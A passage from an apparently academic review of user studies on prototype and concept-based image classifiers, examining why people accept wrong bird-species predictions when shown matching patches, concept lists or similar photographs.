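The ProtoTree version used ten photographs, all of which the model had again classified correctly. Kim and colleagues had found in trials that the full tree overwhelmed people, so they showed participants the model's decisions only up to the last two nodes. Participants then decided whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph, and their two answers led to one of four species.

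| Explanation | Right species chosen, model correct | Right species chosen, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested |
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |

All the results in the first column are better than guessing. ProtoTree's 33.8% is still weak, since participants had to make only two binary decisions. If they did equally well on both, they were right about 58% of the time on each, compared with 50% for guessing.

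The missing entries limit what the results show about overreliance. When the model has classified a photograph correctly, the right species is also the model's first choice. A participant who picks the species with the most convincing explanation will therefore be right whenever that species is the model's first choice. ProtoPNet's 54.5% shows that people could often tell which of the four species the model had ranked first, even without its scores, but not whether they would have noticed an error.

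The GradCAM study did include photographs that the model had misclassified. Participants identified the correct species for 26.4% of these, about the level of guessing, compared with 71.2% when the model was right. The four heat maps for each misclassified photograph were for the model's top three species and the true one. Kim and colleagues also asked which species the model had chosen, and 53.6% of the answers were right, so participants could identify the model's wrong choice fairly often, but not the true species. It is not known whether the same would happen with prototypes. Testing this would require photographs that ProtoPNet had misclassified, with the prototypes of the true species among the options.

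In the ProtoPNet studies, participants' similarity ratings averaged 2.9 out of 4 for the prototypes of species they judged correct. For species they judged incorrect, the average was 2.0 in the agreement task and 2.1 in the distinction task. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood how the model works, because they chose the bird whose prototypes looked most like the photograph. Some of the ratings may have followed from the choice, since a person who has settled on a species may see more resemblance in its prototypes. Either way, participants used the explanation much as its designers intended, so indifference does not explain their weak discrimination. Part of the problem may be that their ratings bore little relation to the model's own similarity scores.

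### Rating one's own understanding, and the price of an explanation

Participants rated their understanding of the model's reasoning three times, from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"). The average rating across all 19 studies was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task. It fell to 3.5 after Kim and colleagues told participants how well they had done.

The pattern was similar for prototypes. In the ProtoPNet agreement study, the ratings were 3.9, 4.0 and 3.7. In the ProtoTree study, where people had been close to guessing, they were 3.7, 3.7 and 3.4. The ProtoTree group's rating did not change after the task, although participants who cannot tell right from wrong predictions have missed something important about the model. Several people wrote that they had expected a better score, and nobody reported doing better than expected. One participant had thought they had "a good idea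 of the model" and was surprised to have done little better than random guessing.

Participants' ratings of their understanding dropped only slightly after feedback. They could reasonably keep most of their rating, because a person can understand that the model compares patches without being able to tell whether a comparison is sound. But a questionnaire alone would have been a poor guide to their performance. Buçinca and colleagues had found the same problem with ratings of trust.

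At the end, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a hypothetical model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the model they had just used. They asked this for three scenarios of increasing risk, for example from identifying birds in a classroom to steering a self-driving car. The table shows how many percentage points of extra accuracy participants asked for on average.

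| Study | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, agreement | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| ProtoPNet, distinction | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| ProtoTree, agreement | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| ProtoTree, first disagreement | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| ProtoTree, distinction | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| All 19 studies | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.9 |

Participants gave these answers after learning their scores, so even those who had just heard that they could barely tell ProtoTree's errors from its successes wanted some extra accuracy in exchange for giving up its explanations. If their answers are taken literally, a person who turns down a model that is four points more accurate accepts 40 more errors per 1,000 photographs to keep an explanation. The agreement results suggest that this explanation would have helped them little in finding errors.

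The answers may not show what people would actually demand, because the question was hypothetical and their answers had no consequences for them. In the version of the screen that Kim and colleagues published in 2021, the slider for ProtoPNet ran from 70% to 100%. Its midpoint was 85%, about five points above the model's accuracy, so people who placed it at random would also have seemed to demand about five extra points on average. The slider's range does not explain why the demands rose with risk. The supplementary material quotes a participant who wanted higher accuracy from an unexplained model as the stakes rose, because there would be no way to question it if it was wrong. Others would have switched to the unexplained model for one extra point of accuracy.

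People may also value explanations for reasons other than catching a specific error. A developer who finds that a bird classifier matched a patch of sky learns something about the model, even if the label was right. HIVE did not test this, and the participants' comments are mostly about being able to check the model.

### Whether the explanations caused the acceptance

Kim and colleagues claim in their abstract that explanations "engender human trust" whether or not they are correct. HIVE had no label-only condition to test this causal claim.

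The omission follows from how Kim and colleagues set up the task. They chose birds and hid the names so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. Someone who saw only a photograph and the words "Species 90" could have done little but guess, so the researchers compared their results with random guessing.

A label-only group would presumably have accepted right and wrong predictions about equally often, giving a d′ near zero. Compared with that assumed baseline, ProtoPNet's explanations improved discrimination, because participants who saw them accepted right predictions nearly 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

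Participants who are guessing may accept more or less than half of the predictions. Someone who knows only that scientists built the model might reasonably assume that it is mostly right and accept 70% or 90% of its labels. The instructions for the ProtoPNet agreement task did not mention that half of the predictions were wrong, and participants learned this only from the feedback afterwards. Those who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 63% of all predictions, but a group shown only the labels might have accepted more or fewer.

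The GradCAM study hints at how a label-only group might have behaved. A heat map on a photograph of a bird shows where the model found its evidence, but not what the predicted species looks like, so it gives a person who doesn't know the species little more information than the label alone. Participants who saw GradCAM's heat maps accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions, against 53.6% for ProtoPNet. If the heat maps added little persuasion, people accept about two thirds of wrong predictions from the label alone, and ProtoPNet's prototypes reduced that share somewhat. But the heat maps may have been persuasive, and the two groups judged different errors because each study used its own model's mistakes. The comparison can't replace a label-only condition, though it does count against reading the 53.6% as evidence that prototypes caused overreliance.

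The supplementary material contains a better comparison. Kim and colleagues repeated the agreement studies for both heat-map methods and added three example photographs of the predicted class. These photographs are prototype explanations in the broad sense, as were the digits in Ford and colleagues' experiments, and they are the main difference between the two versions of each study.

| | Right accepted, heat map only | Right accepted, with examples | Wrong accepted, heat map only | Wrong accepted, with examples |
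|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 83.2% | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 83.6% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 78.4% | 55.2% | 56.4% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 77.2% | 64.4% | 57.2% |

When shown examples, participants accepted 8 to 11 percentage points more of the correct predictions. Their acceptance of wrong predictions fell in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the other, but all four changes were small enough to be due to chance. On the bird photographs, d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.15 to 0.6 for GradCAM and from 0.5 to 0.8 for BagNet. The examples improved discrimination by making participants more willing to accept correct predictions, but participants still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues infer that the mistakes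 of good classifiers are often convincing in themselves.

In the digit experiments, by contrast, examples made misclassifications seem more correct. This is probably because people could already read the digits, so the examples could only make a mistake seem understandable. The people in HIVE did not already know what Species 90 looks like, so a photograph of it gave them new evidence, which often confirmed a right label and sometimes cast doubt on a wrong one.

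### Objections to the design

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that each study had few participants and that those participants had limited background in machine learning. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) raise further objections, including that HIVE's questions are flawed for assessing prototype methods. Participants in their own experiments guess the model's decision rather than judge whether it is right, so these experiments do not measure overreliance.

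One of their objections is that people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar" or "somewhat confident", so fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. This is a fair criticism of the similarity ratings and the average confidence ratings. It applies less to the acceptance rates, which depend only on whether a participant chose an answer on the "correct" or the "incorrect" side of the scale, whatever they meant by "somewhat".

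Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE did not present the models as they work. Kim and colleagues left out the heat maps, scores, weights and species totals of an original ProtoPNet explanation because they wanted to find out what people themselves regard as similar and thought the full display was too complex. If the totals had been shown in the distinction task, participants could also have picked the species with the highest number without looking at the patches.

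Omitting the scores could matter in the agreement task. A user of the real system would see a score beside each pair, and a low one might warn them that the model had found only a weak match. Precise numbers could equally make a wrong label look more scientific. HIVE cannot show which effect the scores would have, so its results for ProtoPNet apply to a simplified explanation. The 2021 version of the agreement screen did keep some of this information by listing the pairs from most to least similar and telling participants that the model gives more importance to the pairs at the top.

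A related complaint is that HIVE grouped the prototypes by species. Participants in the agreement task saw only the prototypes of the predicted species, and so only the evidence for that label, although matches with other species also affect ProtoPNet's scores. Kim and colleagues reasonably considered it unrealistic to ask people to review explanations for all 200 species. Their choice may still have raised acceptance, because somebody who sees five decent matches with Species 90 cannot know whether Species 91 has five better ones. In the distinction task, where participants saw the competing species, they performed well above chance, but only on photographs that the model had classified correctly.

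Davoodi and colleagues withdraw much of their criticism in the case of ProtoTree. They accept HIVE's two tasks as adequate for it because participants followed the same tree structure as the model. ProtoTree is also the method with which participants were worst at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the simplified display is unlikely to explain all of HIVE's negative findings.

Davoodi and colleagues also question how far HIVE's results generalise, because it tested two prototype models on one dataset, with participants who had no known expertise in telling 200 kinds of birds apart. That lack of expertise suits a study of reliance, but the findings may not carry over to ornithologists or radiologists.

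They also criticise the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around matching regions, because a rectangle can cover far more than the area the model matched. In one of their examples, the match lies in the background, but the rectangle also includes part of the animal. Kim and colleagues showed participants the standard rectangles that ProtoPNet's own software produces. A participant who found the birds in two such rectangles alike may have been judging a resemblance that played no part in the prediction.

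## Why a wrong prediction can come with a convincing explanation

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw the matching patches accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Part of the reason is that ProtoPNet predicts the species with the highest total score, and the explanation usually shows that species' prototypes. A wrong species can get the highest score only if its prototypes match the photograph well by the model's own measure, so wrong predictions come with high-scoring matches, just as right ones do.

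### A match without its rival

The example below uses a photograph of a Savannah sparrow and a small ProtoPNet with three prototypes per species. Its scores are invented, and it leaves out the negative weights between species.

| Prototype | Savannah sparrow (true) | Le Conte's sparrow (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Breast | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Wing | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Total | 7.1 | 7.4 |

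If these are the only two species, the totals convert to a probability of 57% for Le Conte's sparrow and 43% for the Savannah sparrow. The user sees only the right-hand column, which shows good matches for the head and wing and a weaker one for the breast. In a different photograph, Le Conte's sparrow might again score 7.4, with the same three matches, while the Savannah sparrow scores only 3.0. The probability of Le Conte's would then be about 99%, but the explanation would look the same. The label depends on the difference between the totals, so a user who sees only the winner's matches can't tell whether the prediction was nearly tied or nearly certain.

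A full ProtoPNet also makes so many comparisons that some good matches are likely to turn up even if the photograph shows a bird that the model cannot identify. It compares 2,000 prototypes with 49 regions of the photograph, which makes 98,000 comparisons. The explanation shows about ten of them, the best region for each prototype of the best-scoring species.

An attentive person may still notice an error if wrong predictions tend to have weaker prototype matches than correct ones, and participants in Kim and colleagues' study did accept correct predictions more often than wrong ones. The argument explains why this difference can be small, but it rests on the model's arithmetic, not on an experiment with people. Kim and colleagues did not test whether seeing the prototypes for the runner-up class would expose an error.

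### Similar to the network, similar to the eye

A high score makes an explanation look convincing only if the network and the user agree on what is similar. Kim and colleagues compared their participants' similarity ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, or almost no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores can't be compared across photographs, so the researchers used a rank correlation, which was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. They were looking for a negative value, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match.

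The two ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence of a gap between the model's judgement and people's. Kim and colleagues take the lack of statistical significance in both as a sign of a gap, but the p-values they report, 0.49 and 0.12, fit a calculation with only about ten data points. With so few, even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance. A true correlation of −0.52 would mean that people and the model agreed to a fair extent. The ProtoTree figure is better evidence of a gap because it is near zero.

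Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, deliberately made prototypes match the wrong part of a bird. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB and picked photographs that the networks classified correctly, with a sensible match such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A program then altered the pixels in the relevant parts of the photograph, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so that the similarity fell at the head and rose somewhere else. People cannot see a change that small. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head, and still predicted the right species.

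In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. They then tested the trained networks on photographs of those species in both compressed and original form. The two versions look nearly identical to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the originals, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently learned to rely on traces of the compression. The explanation showed only two similar-looking patches of bird, with nothing to indicate that compression had affected the score.

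The two results affect reliance differently. A head matched to a stomach looks absurd, so it is more likely to make someone reject a correct label than accept a wrong one. The compression result is more worrying because the patches do look alike, and the viewer will attribute the match to plumage. A compressed photograph of another species might also score highly on the same prototypes because of its compression, and the user would then see a plausible match beside a wrong label. This is an inference, since the experiment recorded explanations only for compressed photographs that the networks classified correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem mild for birds, where people easily spot a nonsensical match, and more serious for medical images. They also found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

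Davoodi and colleagues asked people directly whether the matches looked alike. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four other part-prototype methods on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. In one experiment, paid annotators looked at pairs of prototypes and marked those that showed a relevant and identifying part of the subject. In another, they saw two matches at a time, each showing a prototype and the region the model had paired with it, and marked one, both or neither as conceptually close. In the last, they saw a photograph's ten strongest prototypes, with numbered classes and relative confidence levels, and guessed which class the model had predicted.

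| Method | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Model's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Annotators accepted fewer than half of each method's matches. Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes clearly showed a relevant part, but annotators judged most of its matches dissimilar. The percentages may be slightly low because annotators may have marked only the better of two acceptable matches shown side by side, even though they could mark both.

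A network can classify a photograph correctly even when it resembles the right class's prototype very little, because the photograph only has to be closer to that prototype than to any other. Davoodi and colleagues found an extreme case in which TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven groups of cats and dogs with a single prototype for each, though those prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions it paired them with.

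The last column of the table shows that people can work out ProtoPNet's prediction from its evidence almost every time. The task was fairly easy because annotators could see which class number came up most often and with the highest confidence. Davoodi and colleagues had also kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. A person who guesses the model's answer this way will guess its wrong answers just as readily, without learning that they are wrong.

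If most matches look poor, it may seem odd that the explanations persuade anyone. Davoodi and colleagues do not report the ratings separately for right and wrong predictions, so we cannot tell from their results whether errors came with worse matches. A gap between the two kinds of similarity should lead people to reject good labels as well as accept bad ones. By itself, it explains why people have trouble telling good labels from bad ones, but not why they lean towards accepting them.

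ProtoPNet's oversized rectangles can make a match on background leaves look like a match on the bird, which may make people more likely to accept it. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the area where the heat map exceeded 70%. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues showed people the same matches with both rectangles and outlines, so we can only guess how rectangles affect reliance.

### Wrong boxes and missing boxes

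A concept list can be obviously false, but it can also be entirely true and still accompany a wrong label. The next table shows both cases for the two sparrows, using a CBM with six yes-or-no concepts. The weights and the last three concepts are invented. Both photographs show Savannah sparrows, and the model gives that label when the total is above zero.

| Concept | Weight | Photograph A, true | Photograph A, detected | Photograph B, true | Photograph B, detected |
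|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2 | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| White throat | +1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Notched tail | +1 | no | no | no | no |
| Grey cheek | −1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pale crown stripe | −1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Total | | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The model calls both birds Le Conte's sparrow, with a probability of 73%. Photograph A is the earlier case of the missed stripes, a mistake that a user can spot and correct without knowing anything about sparrows. Experiments like that of Bogani and colleagues can test whether users do find such mistakes.

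In photograph B, all six boxes are correct but the species label is wrong. A careful user who checks the boxes finds no errors and so has more reason to believe the label. The user could get the right species only by entering something false, such as marking the warm-coloured eyebrow as absent.

Two faults can cause the error on photograph B. The list may be too short to separate the species. Suppose 100 photographs share this exact pattern, and 73 show Le Conte's sparrows while 27 show Savannah sparrows. The best rule labels them all Le Conte's and gets 27 wrong, each with a flawless explanation. Or the list may be good enough but the weights poor. If 60 of the 100 were Savannah sparrows, a better rule would label them all Savannah. The boxes look the same in either case, so inspecting them doesn't reveal either fault.

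Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, report results that allow a rough estimate of how much error remains when every concept is right. They used the knee X-rays from the original work on CBMs and built a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true concept values. With all ten clinical features, the oracle's typical error was 0.16 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for a CBM that had to detect the features itself. Most of the CBM's error therefore came from misdetected features, which a radiologist could in principle find. With only one feature in the list, the oracle's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature, and the CBM's error was about the same. Nearly all the error in that case remained even when the feature value was correct, so checking the list would not reveal it.

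Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that short concept lists are common in practice because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. He trained a CBM with 22 concepts on the bird photographs. Given one photograph with a concept and one without it, the model gave the first a higher value for that concept about 94% of the time, yet it predicted the right species for only 47.6% of the photographs. Good concept detection therefore does not guarantee a correct label. These figures do not show how many wrong labels came with a perfect concept list, since a model with 22 concepts will often get one or two of them wrong.

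Even wrongly detected concepts may be hard to notice if they fit the wrong label. In the version of CUB that *Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced, all training photographs of a species have the same concept values, so a network can learn to predict the concepts by recognising the species instead of detecting each concept separately. Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this when they mapped the pixels that influenced each concept prediction. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the one for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. They caution that such maps may be unsuited to CBMs, but if the maps are right, a network that mistakes one sparrow species for another could get several concepts wrong together, all consistent with the wrong species. Margeloiu and colleagues did not test how concept lists with such errors affect users.

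### Concept values that contain more than the concept

The user sees each concept as either detected or not detected, but inside the model it is usually a number, such as 0.62 or 0.93. Information leakage occurs when that number carries information beyond whether the concept is present. For instance, a model might give "striped chest" a value of 0.93 for most Savannah sparrows and 0.62 for most Le Conte's sparrows with some visible striping. The screen shows the concept as detected in both cases, but the label predictor can still use the difference between the values. Two photographs with the same concepts shown as detected may therefore receive different labels for a reason that the user never sees.

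Leakage depends partly on how the model is trained. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values, and the concept detector learns separately. In joint training, both parts learn together to reduce a combination of concept and label errors, so the detector can reduce this combined error by encoding any information that helps predict the label in its outputs.

Margeloiu and colleagues showed this by giving the X-ray models a single concept at a time. A jointly trained model then had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, far below the oracle's 0.59 to 0.80 and hardly worse than the 0.42 for the same kind of model with all ten concepts. One true clinical feature cannot support that accuracy, so the model's value for the concept must have contained other information. Independently trained models had errors close to the oracle's. The result depends on how heavily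 the training penalises concept errors, although Margeloiu and colleagues used the same setting as the original work. They also say that jointly trained models respond less well to interventions, but they state the opposite in a figure caption.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) measure leakage with two scores, one for extra information about the label and one for extra information about other concepts. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and they offer guidelines for reducing leakage.

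Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees that designers should always try to remove leakage. He argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot be accurate because the concepts lack information it needs. He built a model with the same 22 bird concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers, and added a training penalty for label errors that remained after the true concept values had been filled in. Its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for the leak-free model, and it detected concepts about equally well. It also used the concepts in much the same way, since an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the leak-free model. Two separately trained leak-free models share about 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

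This is a good argument about accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga also has a point that a leak-free model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its labels either. But for someone judging a single photograph, a leak-free model's boxes and weights account for the label completely, even if the label is wrong. If the model also uses 500 hidden numbers, the boxes might favour the right species and the hidden numbers might outweigh them, so the user would be checking a list that did not determine the label. However, the leaky model makes about half as many errors. Which model leads to better decisions is an open question, because none of these studies of leakage included users.

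### What people make of an explanation

Kim and colleagues attribute their participants' acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Psychologists have found a more specific effect that could contribute. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and found that they afterwards expressed more confidence that it was true. He argues that people treat the hypothesis as true during the task and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for, which puts viable alternatives at a disadvantage.

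A prototype explanation invites much the same exercise. Someone who rates how well each Species 90 patch fits the photograph is judging how well "Species 90" accounts for the bird, without considering any other species. But Koehler's review concerns people who produced explanations themselves, whereas users of a classifier are given theirs.

*The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments in which everyday explanations made people more confident in the claims they explained. The explanations also changed how reliable people thought the explainer was, which helped account for the increase in confidence. People were therefore treating an explanation partly as a sign of competence. Confidence rose more when the explainer initially had low reliability. If that carries over to classifiers, explanations would be most persuasive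 when users have the most reason for doubt. The experiments did not test concept or prototype explanations.

The experiments that did use concepts or prototypes give these ideas mixed support. In the meal study by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates or ingredients, as expected if people take explanations as a sign of competence. In the digit experiments, however, Kenny and colleagues found that similar examples made people judge individual errors less harshly but didn't improve their opinion of the classifier. The psychological accounts are therefore plausible explanations for overreliance on concepts and prototypes, but none of these experiments isolates them.

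### Whether the explanation lets anyone check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) attributes the difficulty less to people's biases than to the explanations. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

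In their main example, an AI predicts that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but tracing one takes seconds, so the user can accept good answers quickly and spend time only on bad ones. Tracing can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

Fok and Weld then ask instead which of three exits is nearest. The AI names one and draws the path to it. The user can confirm that the path is valid, but would need to see the paths to all three exits to confirm that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld present this as a conjecture and did not test it. It closely describes ProtoPNet's situation, where the prototypes of Le Conte's sparrow show that the photograph fits that species, but the question was which species it fits best.

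A concept list is one-sided in the same way as the original maze. A false box reveals a fault, but six true boxes do not guarantee that the label is right. A false box does not prove the label wrong, either. Suppose a Savannah sparrow has a striped chest, a white throat and a notched tail, and the model misses only the throat. The total is still +3 and the label is right, which Fok and Weld call being right for the wrong reason. A user who rejects the label because of the missing throat is underrelying on the model.

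Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. None of the other 24 shows an improvement clearly due to the explanations. The split is almost too neat, and they sorted the results themselves after the outcomes were published. Some entries also fit badly. Fok and Weld list HIVE as failing to achieve complementary performance, but Kim and colleagues had no unaided group, so their experiments could not test for it. They classify the meal study's explanations as feature importance, although half were similar plates. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and questions about texts. For concepts and prototypes, the theory is a reasonable inference from how the explanations work, but it still needs a direct test.

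Fok and Weld also hold that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' case for ProtoPNet, whose label does come from the matches it displays. The invented sparrow scores support Fok and Weld, because the 7.4 for Le Conte's sparrow accurately reflects the model's reasoning but gives the user no way to discover the 7.1. Faithfulness does matter with compression and leakage, where the model has used something other than what the user checks.

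Researchers count someone who accepts the label for photograph B as overreliant because the prediction is wrong. Yet accepting it was sensible, since the six boxes are right, the model is usually right, and the user does not know the species. Fok and Weld propose to call reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever party they can expect to be more accurate, regardless of the outcome in the individual case. By that standard, accepting photograph B's label is appropriate, while accepting photograph A's is a mistake if the stripes are clearly visible and the user has reason to think they matter. A single overreliance rate combines the two cases, so a high rate may reflect careless users, an incomplete list of concepts, or both.

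## 2022 to 2026: experiments that compare explained with unexplained predictions

HIVE had no label-only condition, so it could not show whether prototypes made people accept more wrong labels or fewer. In two later experiments with bird photographs, people who saw similar training photographs without any markings followed more of the model's errors than people who saw no explanation. Most experiments in this period showed whole photographs instead of ProtoPNet's patches, so they tested prototype explanations in the broad sense.

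### Bird labels with and without similar photographs

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested classifiers that label a photograph by looking up similar ones. The simplest finds the 20 training photographs the network rates as most similar to the input and outputs the most common species among them. Another version collects the 50 most similar photographs, reorders them by how closely their five best-matching patches resemble patches of the input, and bases the label on the top 20. Users saw up to five of the photographs that determined the label, and the patch version also drew boxes around the matching regions.

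The bird part of the study had 355 lay users, about 60 for each type of explanation. Each user accepted or rejected 30 labels, about half of them wrong. Every group saw the model's confidence, and one group saw no explanation. In the table, the estimates of d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) come from group averages. The last column shows how accurate users would be with the same acceptance rates if the model were right 85% of the time, which is close to the classifiers' real accuracy on birds.

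| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Accuracy in the study | d′ | c | Accuracy if 85% of labels were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 58.8% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 | 83% |
| Nearest photographs | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 | 87% |
| Patch-matched photographs, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 61.2% | 65.7% | 1.17 | −0.87 | 85% |
| Patch-matched photographs with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 | 81% |

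Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the nearest photographs tend to fool users, since users who saw them accepted wrong labels at a rate eight percentage points higher than users without an explanation. But they also rejected fewer right labels, 3.7% instead of 10.1%. They distinguished right labels from wrong ones slightly better than the group without explanations, as estimated by d′, and were much more inclined to accept labels.

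The boxes had the opposite effect. They lowered acceptance of wrong labels from 61% to 47% and of right labels from 93% to 86%, with no change in d′, so people became more suspicious but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Suspicion helps when half of the labels are wrong, and users who saw boxes were significantly more accurate than those in every group without them. With a model that is right 85% of the time, the same behaviour would give them an accuracy of 81%, below the 85% they could reach by accepting every label. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, so the last column is only an illustration. A second method of matching patches gave similar results.

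Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the nearest photographs resemble the whole input whether or not the label is right. The patch-matched photographs were more varied, and some boxes marked uninformative background, which may have made users doubt the label. Both the nearest-photograph model and the patch model mislabelled one phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four users who saw the nearest photographs accepted the label, and all three who saw the patch model's boxes rejected it.

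The comparison with the unexplained labels has two weaknesses. Each classifier had its own set of photographs and predictions, so some groups may have faced harder errors than others. Everyone, including the group without explanations, also saw six typical photographs of the predicted species before each bird, so the experiment tested the effect of adding similar photographs to typical ones, not to a label alone.

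The other 354 users judged photographs of familiar objects from ImageNet. Those who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those who saw the nearest photographs. Judging by overall acceptance rates, the group with no explanation accepted about 29% of the wrong labels, and the group with nearest photographs about 44%. An earlier experiment by Nguyen, with a single classifier, had found that nearest photographs helped people on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because each group saw different photographs and predictions.

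In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell avoided this problem by giving every group the same 12 birds and the same AI suggestions, seven of which were correct. The 274 participants first named each bird with the help of reference photographs, then saw the suggestion and gave a final answer. One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw highlights on the pixels that had influenced it, a feature-based explanation that names no concepts. A third instead saw the two most similar training photographs, without species names, and a fourth saw those photographs with highlights.

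| Explanation | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer when the advice was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

When the advice was wrong, people in the two photograph groups combined gave up right answers 12.8 percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6). The photographs also made people adopt right advice more often than the highlights did. People who saw photographs adopted right advice about nine points more often than people who saw no explanation, but Casolin and colleagues report a significant difference only when they pool the no-explanation group with the highlights group.

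These results need some caution because Casolin and colleagues chose their comparisons after seeing the data. They also assigned a score of 50% to any participant who had no relevant case, for example someone who was never right when the AI was wrong. Final accuracy barely differed between the groups, and confidence rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in every group, including the one without explanations, so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

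In a second task, participants guessed the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong and both photographs showed the suggested species, participants who saw the photographs guessed it 33.6 percentage points more often than those who saw only highlights. The photographs made the model more predictable, but this did not protect people from its errors.

### Examples that disagree with the prediction

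The photographs in these explanations mostly showed the predicted species. Nguyen and colleagues displayed only photographs of that species, even if many of the 20 photographs that decided the label showed other birds. Suppose eight of the 20 show Le Conte's sparrows, seven show Savannah sparrows and five show other species. The user sees five photographs of Le Conte's sparrows and a confidence of 40%, but none of the twelve photographs that show a different species.

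Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested what happens when the examples do not match the prediction. They recruited 136 people, most of them from birding and conservation groups or related fields of work, and classed 83 as experts after a short identification test. Participants named 12 birds, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and could then change their answers. For 67 participants, the explanation was the three most similar training photographs, without species names. The others read a sentence describing the bird's features.

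Half of the predictions were wrong, and half of the explanations in each group were what Spitzer and colleagues call incorrect. For photographs, a correct explanation showed three birds of the predicted species, even if the prediction was wrong. An incorrect one included at least two birds of other species. "Correct" therefore means consistent with the model's prediction, so a correct set of photographs can support a wrong prediction.

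This consistency misled the experts most. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the predicted species and 57% of the time if the photographs did not match it (p < 0.001). The written explanations showed no such effect.

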